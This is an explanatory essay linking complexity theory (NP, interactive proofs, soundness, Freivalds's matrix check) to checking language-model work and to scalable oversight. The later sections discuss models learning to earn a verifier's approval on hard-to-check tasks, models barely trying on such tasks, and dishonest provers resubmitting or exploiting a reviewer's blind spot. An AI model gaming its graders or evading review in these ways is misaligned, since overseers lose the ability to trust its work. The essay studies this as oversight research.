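# Probabilistically checkable proofs, P versus NP and the checking of language-model outputs

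## Finding an answer and checking one: the basic definitions

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and randomness it takes to solve a problem. It distinguishes between the resources needed to find a solution and those needed to check one that somebody else has found. For many problems, checking seems to take far fewer resources. Since the 1980s, researchers have also described checkers that come close to certainty by asking a few random questions or reading a few random parts of a proof. AI safety researchers have borrowed these ideas because language models now produce work that their users could not easily redo themselves.

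Suppose a language model gives a user a completed Sudoku grid and a legal memo. The user can check the grid in a few minutes. Every row, column and box must contain the digits 1 to 9, and the digits printed in the original puzzle must be unchanged, since a valid grid with a changed clue solves a different puzzle. After these checks, the user can rely on the grid without knowing how the model produced it or whether the model is good at Sudoku. The memo advises that a client may end a lease early, and it cites six cases. The user can easily look up whether the cases exist and whether the quotations match. Deciding whether the cases support the advice requires legal judgment, and finding out whether the memo omits a case that contradicts the advice may take as long as writing a memo from scratch.

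### Problems, certificates and NP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as "does this Sudoku puzzle have a solution?" An algorithm solves the problem if it gives the right answer on every input. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official statement of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problem, defines an algorithm as running in polynomial time if, for some fixed number k, it always finishes within n^k + k steps on inputs of length n. P is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

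Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "fast". Cook points out that a program needing n^100 steps could never finish, even on an input of length 10. The definition also concerns how running time grows with input size, so it is uninformative about ordinary Sudoku, which has only finitely many 9-by-9 puzzles that a big enough table could answer. Theorists therefore study grids of every size.

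NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a fast program can check. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a number k and a polynomial-time checking relation R such that an input w is a yes-instance exactly when some string y, no longer than |w|^k, makes R(w, y) true. The string y is called a certificate for w. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition, not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore y and solve w directly.

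Graph 3-colouring is a standard example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The question is whether one can paint every vertex red, green or blue so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. For example, a graph might have five vertices, A to E, and seven edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D, D–E and A–E. One certificate is A red, B green, C blue, D red and E green, and checking it takes seven comparisons. Someone without the certificate could try all 3^5 = 243 ways of painting the graph, of which 12 work. With 100 vertices, the checker makes at most 4,950 comparisons, but there are about 5 × 10^47 ways to paint the graph. Cleverer searches exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every graph.

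The 3-colouring problem is also NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and a polynomial-time translation turns any other problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-colouring would therefore mean that every problem in NP is also in P. Sudoku is a similar problem, with 81 cells, nine colours and 810 pairs of cells that must differ.

Adding the edge A–D to the small graph makes a 3-colouring impossible, because A, B, C and D are then all joined to one another and would need four colours. In this graph, identifying those four vertices is enough to prove that the answer is no. For graphs in general, nobody knows a short certificate for "no 3-colouring exists", since the failure of one colouring proves nothing about the rest. The definition of NP requires short evidence only for "yes". Oded Goldreich (2007) explains in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that one can prove an object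 contains some easily recognised structure by presenting the structure, but proving that it contains none seems hard. The memo's implicit claim that no contrary case exists is of this harder kind.

A more basic difficulty with the memo is that nobody has written down the checking relation R. Cook concludes that a fast algorithm for all of NP would help with work such as designing aeroplane wings or composing music to the extent that one can find an efficient algorithm "for recognizing a good result". The same goes for legal advice. Theorems about NP apply to the parts of a memo for which somebody can supply a checking relation, and it isn't obvious how large those parts are.

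### Provers, verifiers and their errors

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) redescribed NP as an exchange between two machines, a prover and a verifier. The prover finds the certificate, taking as long as it needs. The verifier reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it in polynomial time. Goldreich stresses that the verifier does not trust the prover, since otherwise it would need no proof. When a language model produces the answer, the model is the prover, and the verifier is whatever program, model or person decides whether to accept it.

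The 1985 paper then allowed the verifier to toss coins and ask the prover questions. Goldwasser and colleagues compared NP proofs to those that can be written in a book, and their own to proofs that a lecturer explains in class. Coin tosses introduce a chance of error, so two numbers are needed to describe such a proof system.

- **Completeness, c.** If the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c.
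- **Soundness, s.** If the claim is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

A good system has c near 1 and s near 0, since a smaller s is a stronger guarantee. The 3-colouring check that reads every edge has c = 1 and s = 0. Goldreich's definition of an interactive proof requires c = 1 and s = 1/2.

The words "whatever the prover does" mean that the probability s applies even to the worst false claim and the most capable dishonest prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and has studied the verifier's program. The probability is over the verifier's own coin tosses, not over typical claims or provers. As *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) explains, the verifier need only trust its own coins and need not trust or even know the machine it is dealing with. A report that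 some checker caught 95% of wrong answers in a trial is a different kind of statement, because it describes only those wrong answers from the particular provers that wrote them.

Goldreich's main example shows how to prove something about every possible prover. The prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its vertex names at random, sends the result to the prover, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs do differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell, so c = 1. If they are the same graph under different names, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the verifier picked. No prover can then name the right graph more than half the time, whatever its power, reasoning or goals, so s = 1/2.

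The protocol also checks a claim for which nobody knows a short written certificate. It works only because the prover cannot see the coin. Goldreich notes that if the prover could predict the verifier's questions, it could write out all its answers in advance, and the conversation would add nothing to an ordinary NP proof.

A verifier can reduce an error of one half by repeating the check with a fresh coin toss each time and accepting only if the prover passes every run. A check that misses a false claim half the time misses it k times in a row with probability 2^-k, so ten runs bring the error to 1 in 1,024 and twenty bring it below one in a million. This is called amplification. Goldreich illustrates it with a fable in which Athena claims to taste the difference between nectar from old jars and nectar from new ones. Zeus has her served a hundred glasses, each from a jar chosen at random,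 and she correctly names the source of every one. If the nectars had tasted the same, her chance of doing so would have been 2^-100.

If one run has soundness error s, then k runs have error s^k, which shrinks slowly when s is close to 1. The earlier five-vertex graph with the extra edge A–D has no 3-colouring, but a dishonest prover could still submit the earlier colouring to a verifier that checks one of the eight edges at random. Only A–D is wrong, so the false colouring passes with probability 7/8. Getting the error below 1% takes 35 runs, so the verifier would do better to read all eight edges.

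When c is below 1, even an honest prover sometimes fails. Suppose c = 0.9 and s = 0.5. If the verifier requires ten passes out of ten, it accepts a false claim about once in a thousand tries, but it accepts a true one only 35% of the time. The verifier can instead count passes and accept when the fraction of passes reaches a threshold between s and c. Goldwasser and colleagues use a majority vote, which suits a system where c is well above one half and s is well below it. With 100 runs and a threshold of 70 passes, the verifier accepts a false claim about once in 25,000 times and rejects a true one less than once in ten million.

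All of these figures assume that each run uses fresh randomness and that the bound s holds for each run, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If a judge misunderstands the claim in the same way on every run, repeating the check does not make it more reliable.

### Where the ideas came from

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a letter (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, 1956) asking how quickly the number of steps must grow for a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof n symbols long. He reasoned that if it grew only like n or n², machines could replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, says one can see in the letter the first formulation of the P versus NP question, but it came to light only around 1989, after the theory had developed without it. Cook (1971),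 in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, showed that a fast method for recognising logical tautologies would give a fast method for every problem in what is now NP. Leonid Levin reached similar results independently, and Richard Karp soon showed the same for 20 more problems and introduced the names P and NP. Whether the two classes are equal was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. In the 1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and, independently, László Babai introduced interactive proofs. In Babai's version, a verifier called Arthur puts questions to Merlin, who is all-powerful and untrusted. That work led to the PCP theorem in 1992. As the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 1992 Awards* summarises it, the theorem says that every proof has a somewhat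 longer version that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits.

### The verifiers in use on language models

An oracle is a black box that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. In 1971, Cook used oracles to compare the difficulty of problems by asking what a machine could solve quickly if it had an oracle for another problem. Theorists now also use oracles to represent the judgment of a person or a trained model.

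That second use is needed because only some of the verifiers that people apply to language models are programs with known error bounds. We can call those programs exact checkers. Examples include the Sudoku check and proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An exact checker's result applies only to the specific claim it tests. For example, running a set of software tests determines whether a program passes them, but a program that passes may still be incorrect.

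A learned judge is a trained model used as a verifier. It may be a language model instructed to grade an answer, or a smaller model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Nobody can prove a value of s for it. Developers measure how often it errs on answers whose quality they already know, then hope that new answers resemble those. One can likewise measure human reviewers' errors but not bound them. Their accuracy also varies with expertise, fatigue and available time, so the same lawyer counts as a different verifier with ten minutes to check the lease memo than with a day.

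These verifiers do their work at three points in the life of an answer:

| Use | What happens | Usual verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Picking among samples | The model writes many answers and the verifier keeps one | Exact checker where the task has one, otherwise a learned judge |
| Rewarding a model in training | The verifier's verdict becomes the score that training pushes upwards | The same, since training may need millions of verdicts |
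| Reviewing finished work | Somebody decides whether to use the answer | People, often with help from programs and learned judges |

People also take part in training indirectly, by supplying the comparisons used to train learned judges. Some human review is meant only to assess a model's answers as a group. For example, John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes consulting projects that estimate whether a language model's overall error rate is acceptable. Such an estimate is useful to a company, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

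The three uses test soundness to different degrees. A reviewer sees whatever answers the model happens to give. Training shifts the model toward whatever the verifier rewards, so if the verifier accepts some style of wrong answer, the model may well learn to produce it. A guarantee against every prover would therefore be most useful in training.

All three kinds of verifier would probably check the lease memo. A program can confirm, with a bound on its error, that the six citations match real cases. A model trained to judge can compare each quotation with the point it is meant to support, and a lawyer can decide whether the advice is sound, but neither of these checks has an error bound.

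## How large the gap between finding and checking is known to be

Most complexity theorists believe that for some problems in NP, finding a certificate takes far more time than checking one, but nobody has proved this. Researchers have proved narrower results about particular problems, and in the autumn of 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic settled several of the best-known open questions about those problems. Some of the new results narrow the gap between finding and checking, and others confirm that a gap exists.

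### What P ≠ NP would mean

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program answers the 3-colouring question correctly for every graph, and the same goes for every other NP-complete problem. This is weaker than it may sound, although people often cite it to argue that AI systems' work will be easier to check than to produce.

P ≠ NP would mean only that every fast program for 3-colouring fails on some graphs, which may be nothing like typical ones. If a coin toss decides whether to join each pair of 100 vertices, the resulting graph contains on average about 61,000 sets of four vertices that are all joined to one another. A single such set rules out a 3-colouring, so a program could search the roughly four million possible sets, answer "no" if it finds one that is fully joined and "yes" otherwise, and almost never be wrong about graphs drawn this way. Average-case complexity is the study of how hard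 problems are on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because a code that resists attack for only a few keys is useless, and nobody knows how to derive hardness for nearly all keys from P ≠ NP alone.

P ≠ NP would also not determine how fast the difficulty grows. An algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, is not polynomial, since its exponent grows without limit. But the exponent is only 4 when n is 65,536, and 6 when n is 2^64. As with 9-by-9 Sudoku, a statement about growth doesn't determine the difficulty at one fixed size. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that P might equal NP because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P ≠ NP might hold while existing programs work well on the problems people care about.

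### How close a proof is

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and complexity theorists disagreed about how long it would stay open. On November 25, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but eight days later he wrote on Computational Complexity that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good way to do that. A commenter replied that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, although that proof also had to rule out every possible arrangement.

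The belief that P ≠ NP rests on indirect evidence. Bill Gasarch gave his reasons for it in a note from about 2024, published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. Many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, but he gave more weight to the fact that one such algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. He also endorsed two other conjectures in the note, based only on failed attempts and his own opinion. One was that no algorithm can tell in n^(2-ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero, whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The other was a similar claim about finding shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, starting from a proof by an Anthropic model. Although the exponent for the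 first problem fell only from 2 to 1.9992, the result showed that decades of failed attempts were poor evidence that no better algorithm existed.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A conjecture about 3-SAT that is much stronger than P ≠ NP was also disproved in October 2026. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem theorists usually start from. Its input is a list of clauses about n true-or-false variables, each with at most three conditions, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the list, but finding one by exhaustive search can require trying all 2^n assignments.

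John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that is faster than exhaustive search. Its running time grows like φ^n, where n is the number of variables and φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. With 100 variables, that reduces roughly 10^30 steps to about 8 × 10^20. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, researchers could keep lowering the base of the exponential, but they could not bring it as close to 1 as they liked.

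OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on October 26, and Anthropic posted its own the next day. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. A running time of 2^o(n) has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so for every ε above zero it is eventually below 2^(εn). Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof within about a month.

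The improvement grows extremely slowly with the number of variables, n. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If we ignore the constant of proportionality and take logarithms to base 2, this expression equals n when there are 2^16 variables, three quarters of n when there are 2^64, and half of n when there are 2^256. The real algorithm does far worse. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version achieving the stated bound simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything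 else.

So the refutation narrows the conjectured gap without changing what anyone can compute. It puts the time needed to solve 3-SAT below every exponential 2^(cn), but no known algorithm runs in close to polynomial time. The new bound also covers 3-colouring, because OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed limit on clause length. Two true-or-false variables can record a vertex's colour, so a 100-vertex graph becomes a formula with 200 variables and at most four conditions per clause. Other problems in NP do not benefit. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT than anyone has found.

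Engineers solve large satisfiability problems with programs that use conflict-driven clause learning. Such a program guesses the values of variables one at a time. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. It can take exponential time on some formulas, but it handles many that arise in practice. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. He also wondered what a practical algorithm for all of NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

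The refutation did affect theory, though, because researchers had derived many lower bounds on other problems by assuming the hypothesis. Those bounds may still be true, but they now lack a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

He went back up to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. This is an analogue of P ≠ NP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s, for calculations that use only additions and multiplications. The central example is the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. To compute it from the definition, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products over all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the terms, and it takes only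 polynomially many operations. The companies proved that the permanent takes more than any polynomial number of operations. P versus NP is still open because, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calculations restricted to additions and multiplications may be much weaker than ordinary programs, which can also work on individual bits.

### A proved gap: multiplying matrices

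Matrix multiplication is one of the few problems for which researchers have bounds on both the time needed to find an answer and the time needed to check one. It is in P, so P versus NP has no bearing on it. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B combines each row of A with each column of B by multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results. Each of the n² entries of the product takes n multiplications, so the total is n³.

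Suppose a prover returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check this without multiplying the matrices again:

1. Toss a coin n times to choose a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and accept if the two columns agree.

The verifier avoids computing AB by computing A(Br), which always equals (AB)r. This takes two multiplications of a matrix by a single column, each requiring on the order of n² operations. The third step also requires on the order of n² operations.

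If C is correct, the test always accepts, so its completeness is c = 1. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if Dr is all zeros, so row i of D times r must be zero. With every coin toss fixed except the one for position j, the total for row i is some fixed number if that last toss gives 0, and that number plus d if it gives 1. These totals differ, so at most one of them can be zero, and the test accepts with probability at most 1/2. This holds for any wrong C, provided the prover commits to it before seeing r.

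For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover writes 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects. The test catches this error exactly when the second toss gives 1.

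Twenty runs bring the chance of error below one in a million. The verifier can get nearly the same assurance with less computation by choosing each entry of r from the whole numbers 0 to 999,999. By the same argument, at most one of the million values in position j can make the verifier miss the mistake, so a single run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of error. All of this assumes exact arithmetic. If the matrices contain rounded decimals, the verifier has to tolerate small differences and may miss a small mistake.

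With n = 1,000, one run of the check takes about six million additions and multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes about two billion. This comparison doesn't establish a gap, because somebody might find a faster way to multiply. Theorists describe the best possible method by an exponent, ω, which Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) define in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* as the greatest lower bound on the numbers ρ for which about n^ρ operations are enough. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 2.81, and by 2026 researchers had brought the bound down to about 2.371. Alman and Li (2026) wrote that the only known lower bound was 2, which follows just from the number of entries, and that researchers often conjectured ω = 2. If that conjecture is correct, multiplying very large matrices takes hardly more operations than checking the product.

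OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 9/4 in October 2026 and proved a matching lower bound on November 24, so ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had not expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the precise result. For n ≥ 2, every circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices contains at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total, rounded up to a whole number. This count excludes additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. It therefore also excludes the multiplications by r in Freivalds's test, so one run of the test takes only n² multiplications.

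| Task | Multiplications counted at n = 1,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the schoolbook method | 1,000,000,000 | n³ |
| Multiplying by Strassen's 1969 method, with the matrices padded to 1,024 rows | 282,475,249 | about n^2.81 |
| Multiplying by any method (lower bound) | 2,811,707 | n^(9/4)/2 |
| Checking with one run of Freivalds's test | 1,000,000 | n² |

The theorem guarantees that multiplying takes at least n^(1/4)/2 times as many counted operations as checking, which is only 2.8 times as many at n = 1,000 and about 16 times as many for matrices with a million rows. This guaranteed ratio depends on the paper's written argument, since the Lean proof covers the exponent but not the exact count, and it leaves out division. With the methods in the table, the ratio at n = 1,000 is in the hundreds. The October upper bound doesn't help anyone multiply matrices of ordinary size.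 According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's argument identifies no size at which its method would be competitive, although *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm.

The November paper also gives some idea of how far researchers may be from proving P ≠ NP. One step in it leads to a lower bound on circuits of simple logic gates that test whether a list contains a repeated item. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this is the first bound of its kind to grow faster than linearly with the input, though only by a power of a logarithm. To prove P ≠ NP this way, researchers would need a bound that grows faster than every polynomial for some problem in NP.

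### Claims that something does not exist

In all of these examples, a correct answer comes with a colouring, an assignment or a product to check. The claim "this program has no bug" is different. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit input and always finishes quickly, and a fast test can check its output against a precise specification. A single input on which the program goes wrong is a short certificate that it has a bug. Showing by testing alone that it has none would require trying all 2^64 inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second.

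The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates that a fast program can check. "Does this graph have no 3-colouring?" is in coNP because a 3-colouring proves that the answer is no. "Is this program free of bugs?" is also in coNP under the conditions just described. If a program may run for any length of time, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can answer this question for every program.

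Some claims of non-existence have short certificates. A graph has no 2-colouring exactly when it contains a closed loop with an odd number of edges, so a prover can point to such a loop. Four vertices all joined to one another rule out a 3-colouring, but many graphs with no 3-colouring contain no such set. The smallest example is a ring of five vertices, all joined to a sixth in the middle. The ring alone needs three colours, and the middle vertex then needs a fourth. Any larger ring with an odd number of vertices, all joined to a middle vertex, also has no 3-colouring, but deleting any one vertex from such a graph makes the rest 3-colourable. A prover therefore can't always point to a small part of the graph as evidence.

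It is also unknown whether every problem in coNP is in NP, and most theorists expect that the answer is no. If P = NP, the two classes are the same, because a program that solves a problem quickly also solves the opposite problem when its answers are swapped. A proof that the classes differ would therefore prove P ≠ NP. It would also mean that no proof system gives every graph without a 3-colouring a proof that is both short and quick to check. Particular cases could still have short proofs, and engineers have produced machine-checked proofs that particular programs meet their specifications.

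A language model that reports a bug can thus supply an input that triggers it, and the user can check by running the program on that input. A model that reports finding no bugs may have no comparable evidence to offer, even when it is right. The lease memo's claim that no contrary case exists falls between the two. It covers every published judgment, just as a claim that a program has no bugs covers every input, but the judgments are finite in number and a lawyer with enough time could read them all. Each extra bit of input, by contrast, doubles the number of cases that a program's tester would have to try.

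## The argument that AI work is easier to check than to produce

People increasingly give language models work that they couldn't do themselves, and then have to decide whether to accept the result. Some AI safety researchers argue that this is manageable because judging work is generally easier than doing it, and they cite the widespread belief that P ≠ NP in support. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

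1. The task has answers with short certificates.
2. A cheap and accurate verifier for those certificates exists.
3. We possess that verifier.
4. What the verifier checks is what we want.

If all four hold, a weak overseer can supervise a strong model by accepting only the answers that pass.

If checking only has to take polynomial time, the definition of NP supplies the first two premises for one kind of task, finding a certificate for a problem in NP. For example, an overseer who checks 3-colourings with a program will never accept a false one, however capable the model that produced it. But a claim that a graph has no 3-colouring may have no certificate that can be checked in polynomial time.

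The definition of NP doesn't guarantee that anyone has the verifier. Suppose there is a definite answer to whether the lease memo gives sound advice. Then either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is a fast and perfectly accurate verifier for that question, but nobody can tell which without already knowing the answer. Theorists rarely face this difficulty, because they normally prove that a problem is in NP by writing down its checking relation.

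The definition also doesn't require the checking relation R to match what anyone wants. In complexity theory, R defines the problem, so any certificate that satisfies R is correct. But a user starts with something they want, and somebody has to choose an R to represent it.

The argument doesn't assume that P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, some certificates are hard to find, which affects how much a user gains by having a model find them, but not whether the check works. For example, Freivalds's test lets a user rely on a model's matrix products even though multiplying matrices is in P.

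### Why researchers expect checking to be easier

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model to predict a user's judgments of outcomes, and a second model to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. Since the user only has to judge outcomes, the method could produce systems that do things the user can't. The proposal depends on the explicit assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or it could refer to something like the formal notions of difficulty in complexity theory.

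They made an exception for outputs that are only "yes" or "no", which can take as much work to judge as the question takes to answer. In their view, the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which amounts to asking for a certificate. But an explanation works as a certificate only if wrong answers can't come with convincing explanations. A program that compares the colours at the ends of every edge will reject any colouring of an uncolourable graph, but nothing comparable prevents a persuasive explanation of bad legal advice.

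Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended a broader version of this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He used P ≠ NP as his formal example and took the others from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

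His most quantitative example was peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees made the same decision on a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions, roughly the share NeurIPS accepts, would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a mistake. The result is still some evidence that reviewers can learn something about a paper in about 1% of the time it took to write.

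Leike also described cases where evaluation is hard. Nutritional supplements often don't contain what their labels claim. A laboratory could check this accurately, but most buyers don't have one, and the market fills with poor products. Cryptography provides a different kind of example. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

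The AI researcher Jason Wei connected ease of checking to training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily people can check the results. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His law gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
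3. The verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on it by proposing arrangements and measuring them. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest or writing good test cases for a program. He also mentions tasks that are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

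Wei's law concerns what developers can train a model to do, but an overseer needs to know whether to believe a particular answer. A model can be trained successfully and still give answers the overseer shouldn't believe if the verdicts used in training don't match what people want, because training makes the model better at earning good verdicts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says the misbehaviour it describes in current models is probably caused mainly by how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. It adds that models seem to barely try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual writing.

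### Wentworth's halting program

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that people who think about P and NP draw their intuition from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so P ≠ NP, he wrote, shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check.

He then gave an example of a task that is easier to do than to check, which is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. A program that only prints the number 1 will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program settles the question only if it stops. For example, a program could go through every possible proof in ordinary arithmetic and stop if it finds a proof of a contradiction. Mathematicians are confident that this program would run forever,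 but running it could never confirm that.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that P ≠ NP is about decision problems and leaves open what counts as evidence. If one can choose the form of evidence, checking is never harder than producing, because the verifier can ignore what the prover sends and run the prover's method for finding proofs itself. The argument is correct but of little use to a weak overseer, who would have to repeat the strong model's work.

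The halting example is odd, as her reply points out, because the producer chooses one convenient program, while the checker has to deal with any program and receives no evidence. Another commenter's example has the same structure. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but as far as anyone knew, it was very hard to tell from a large number alone whether it was such a product. A prover who submits 8,051 can add that it is 83 × 97, and the user then needs only to multiply the factors and check that each is prime. The prover already had the factors, so including them takes no extra work.

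Programmers can also supply evidence that a program halts, such as a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and can't go below zero. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato made the general idea precise by comparing programs that discover true statements about other programs with programs that check statements they are given.

### Rejecting whatever is unclear

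Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, gave a more practical reply to Wentworth. Suppose he asks someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, he would need precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall" to judge it, but he can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, if he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches arithmetic for a contradiction, he can reject it and ask for another.

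On this view, an overseer only needs to recognise at least one good answer as good, provided no bad answer looks equally good. It doesn't need to be able to judge every possible answer. To find a program that halts, for example, an overseer could accept only programs without loops or recursion. Every such program halts, and checking for loops is easy.

An overseer who insists on clarity also rejects good answers. A program without loops can't do much, and the best answer to a hard question may be one that no reviewer can follow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, raise this possibility for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. If every sound solution relies on concepts that people don't have, the overseer will reject them all.

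### Errors that nobody notices

Wentworth answered that asking again only helps when the overseer realises something is unclear. A prover trying to get a wrong answer accepted will look for one that seems clear.

Repeated requests can make a reviewer more likely to accept a flawed answer. Suppose a reviewer rejects each flawed answer with probability 95%, and a model produces only flawed answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the reviewer has accepted at least one is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Amplification reduces the chance of accepting a flawed answer because the verifier repeats its check on a single answer and requires it to pass every time. An overseer whose checker has no soundness error can ask again as often as they like. One who relies on judgment should count the rejections and treat a long run of them as a warning.

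An overseer facing an adversary also has to be right about every program the author could submit, not just the programs that honest authors tend to write. The definition of soundness includes the same requirement, since it covers whatever the prover does. Suppose a program could contain any of 1,000 kinds of flaw and a reviewer recognises all but one. If flaws arise by accident and every kind is equally likely, the reviewer misses one flaw in a thousand. If the author knows which kind the reviewer can't recognise and uses it deliberately, the reviewer misses it every time.

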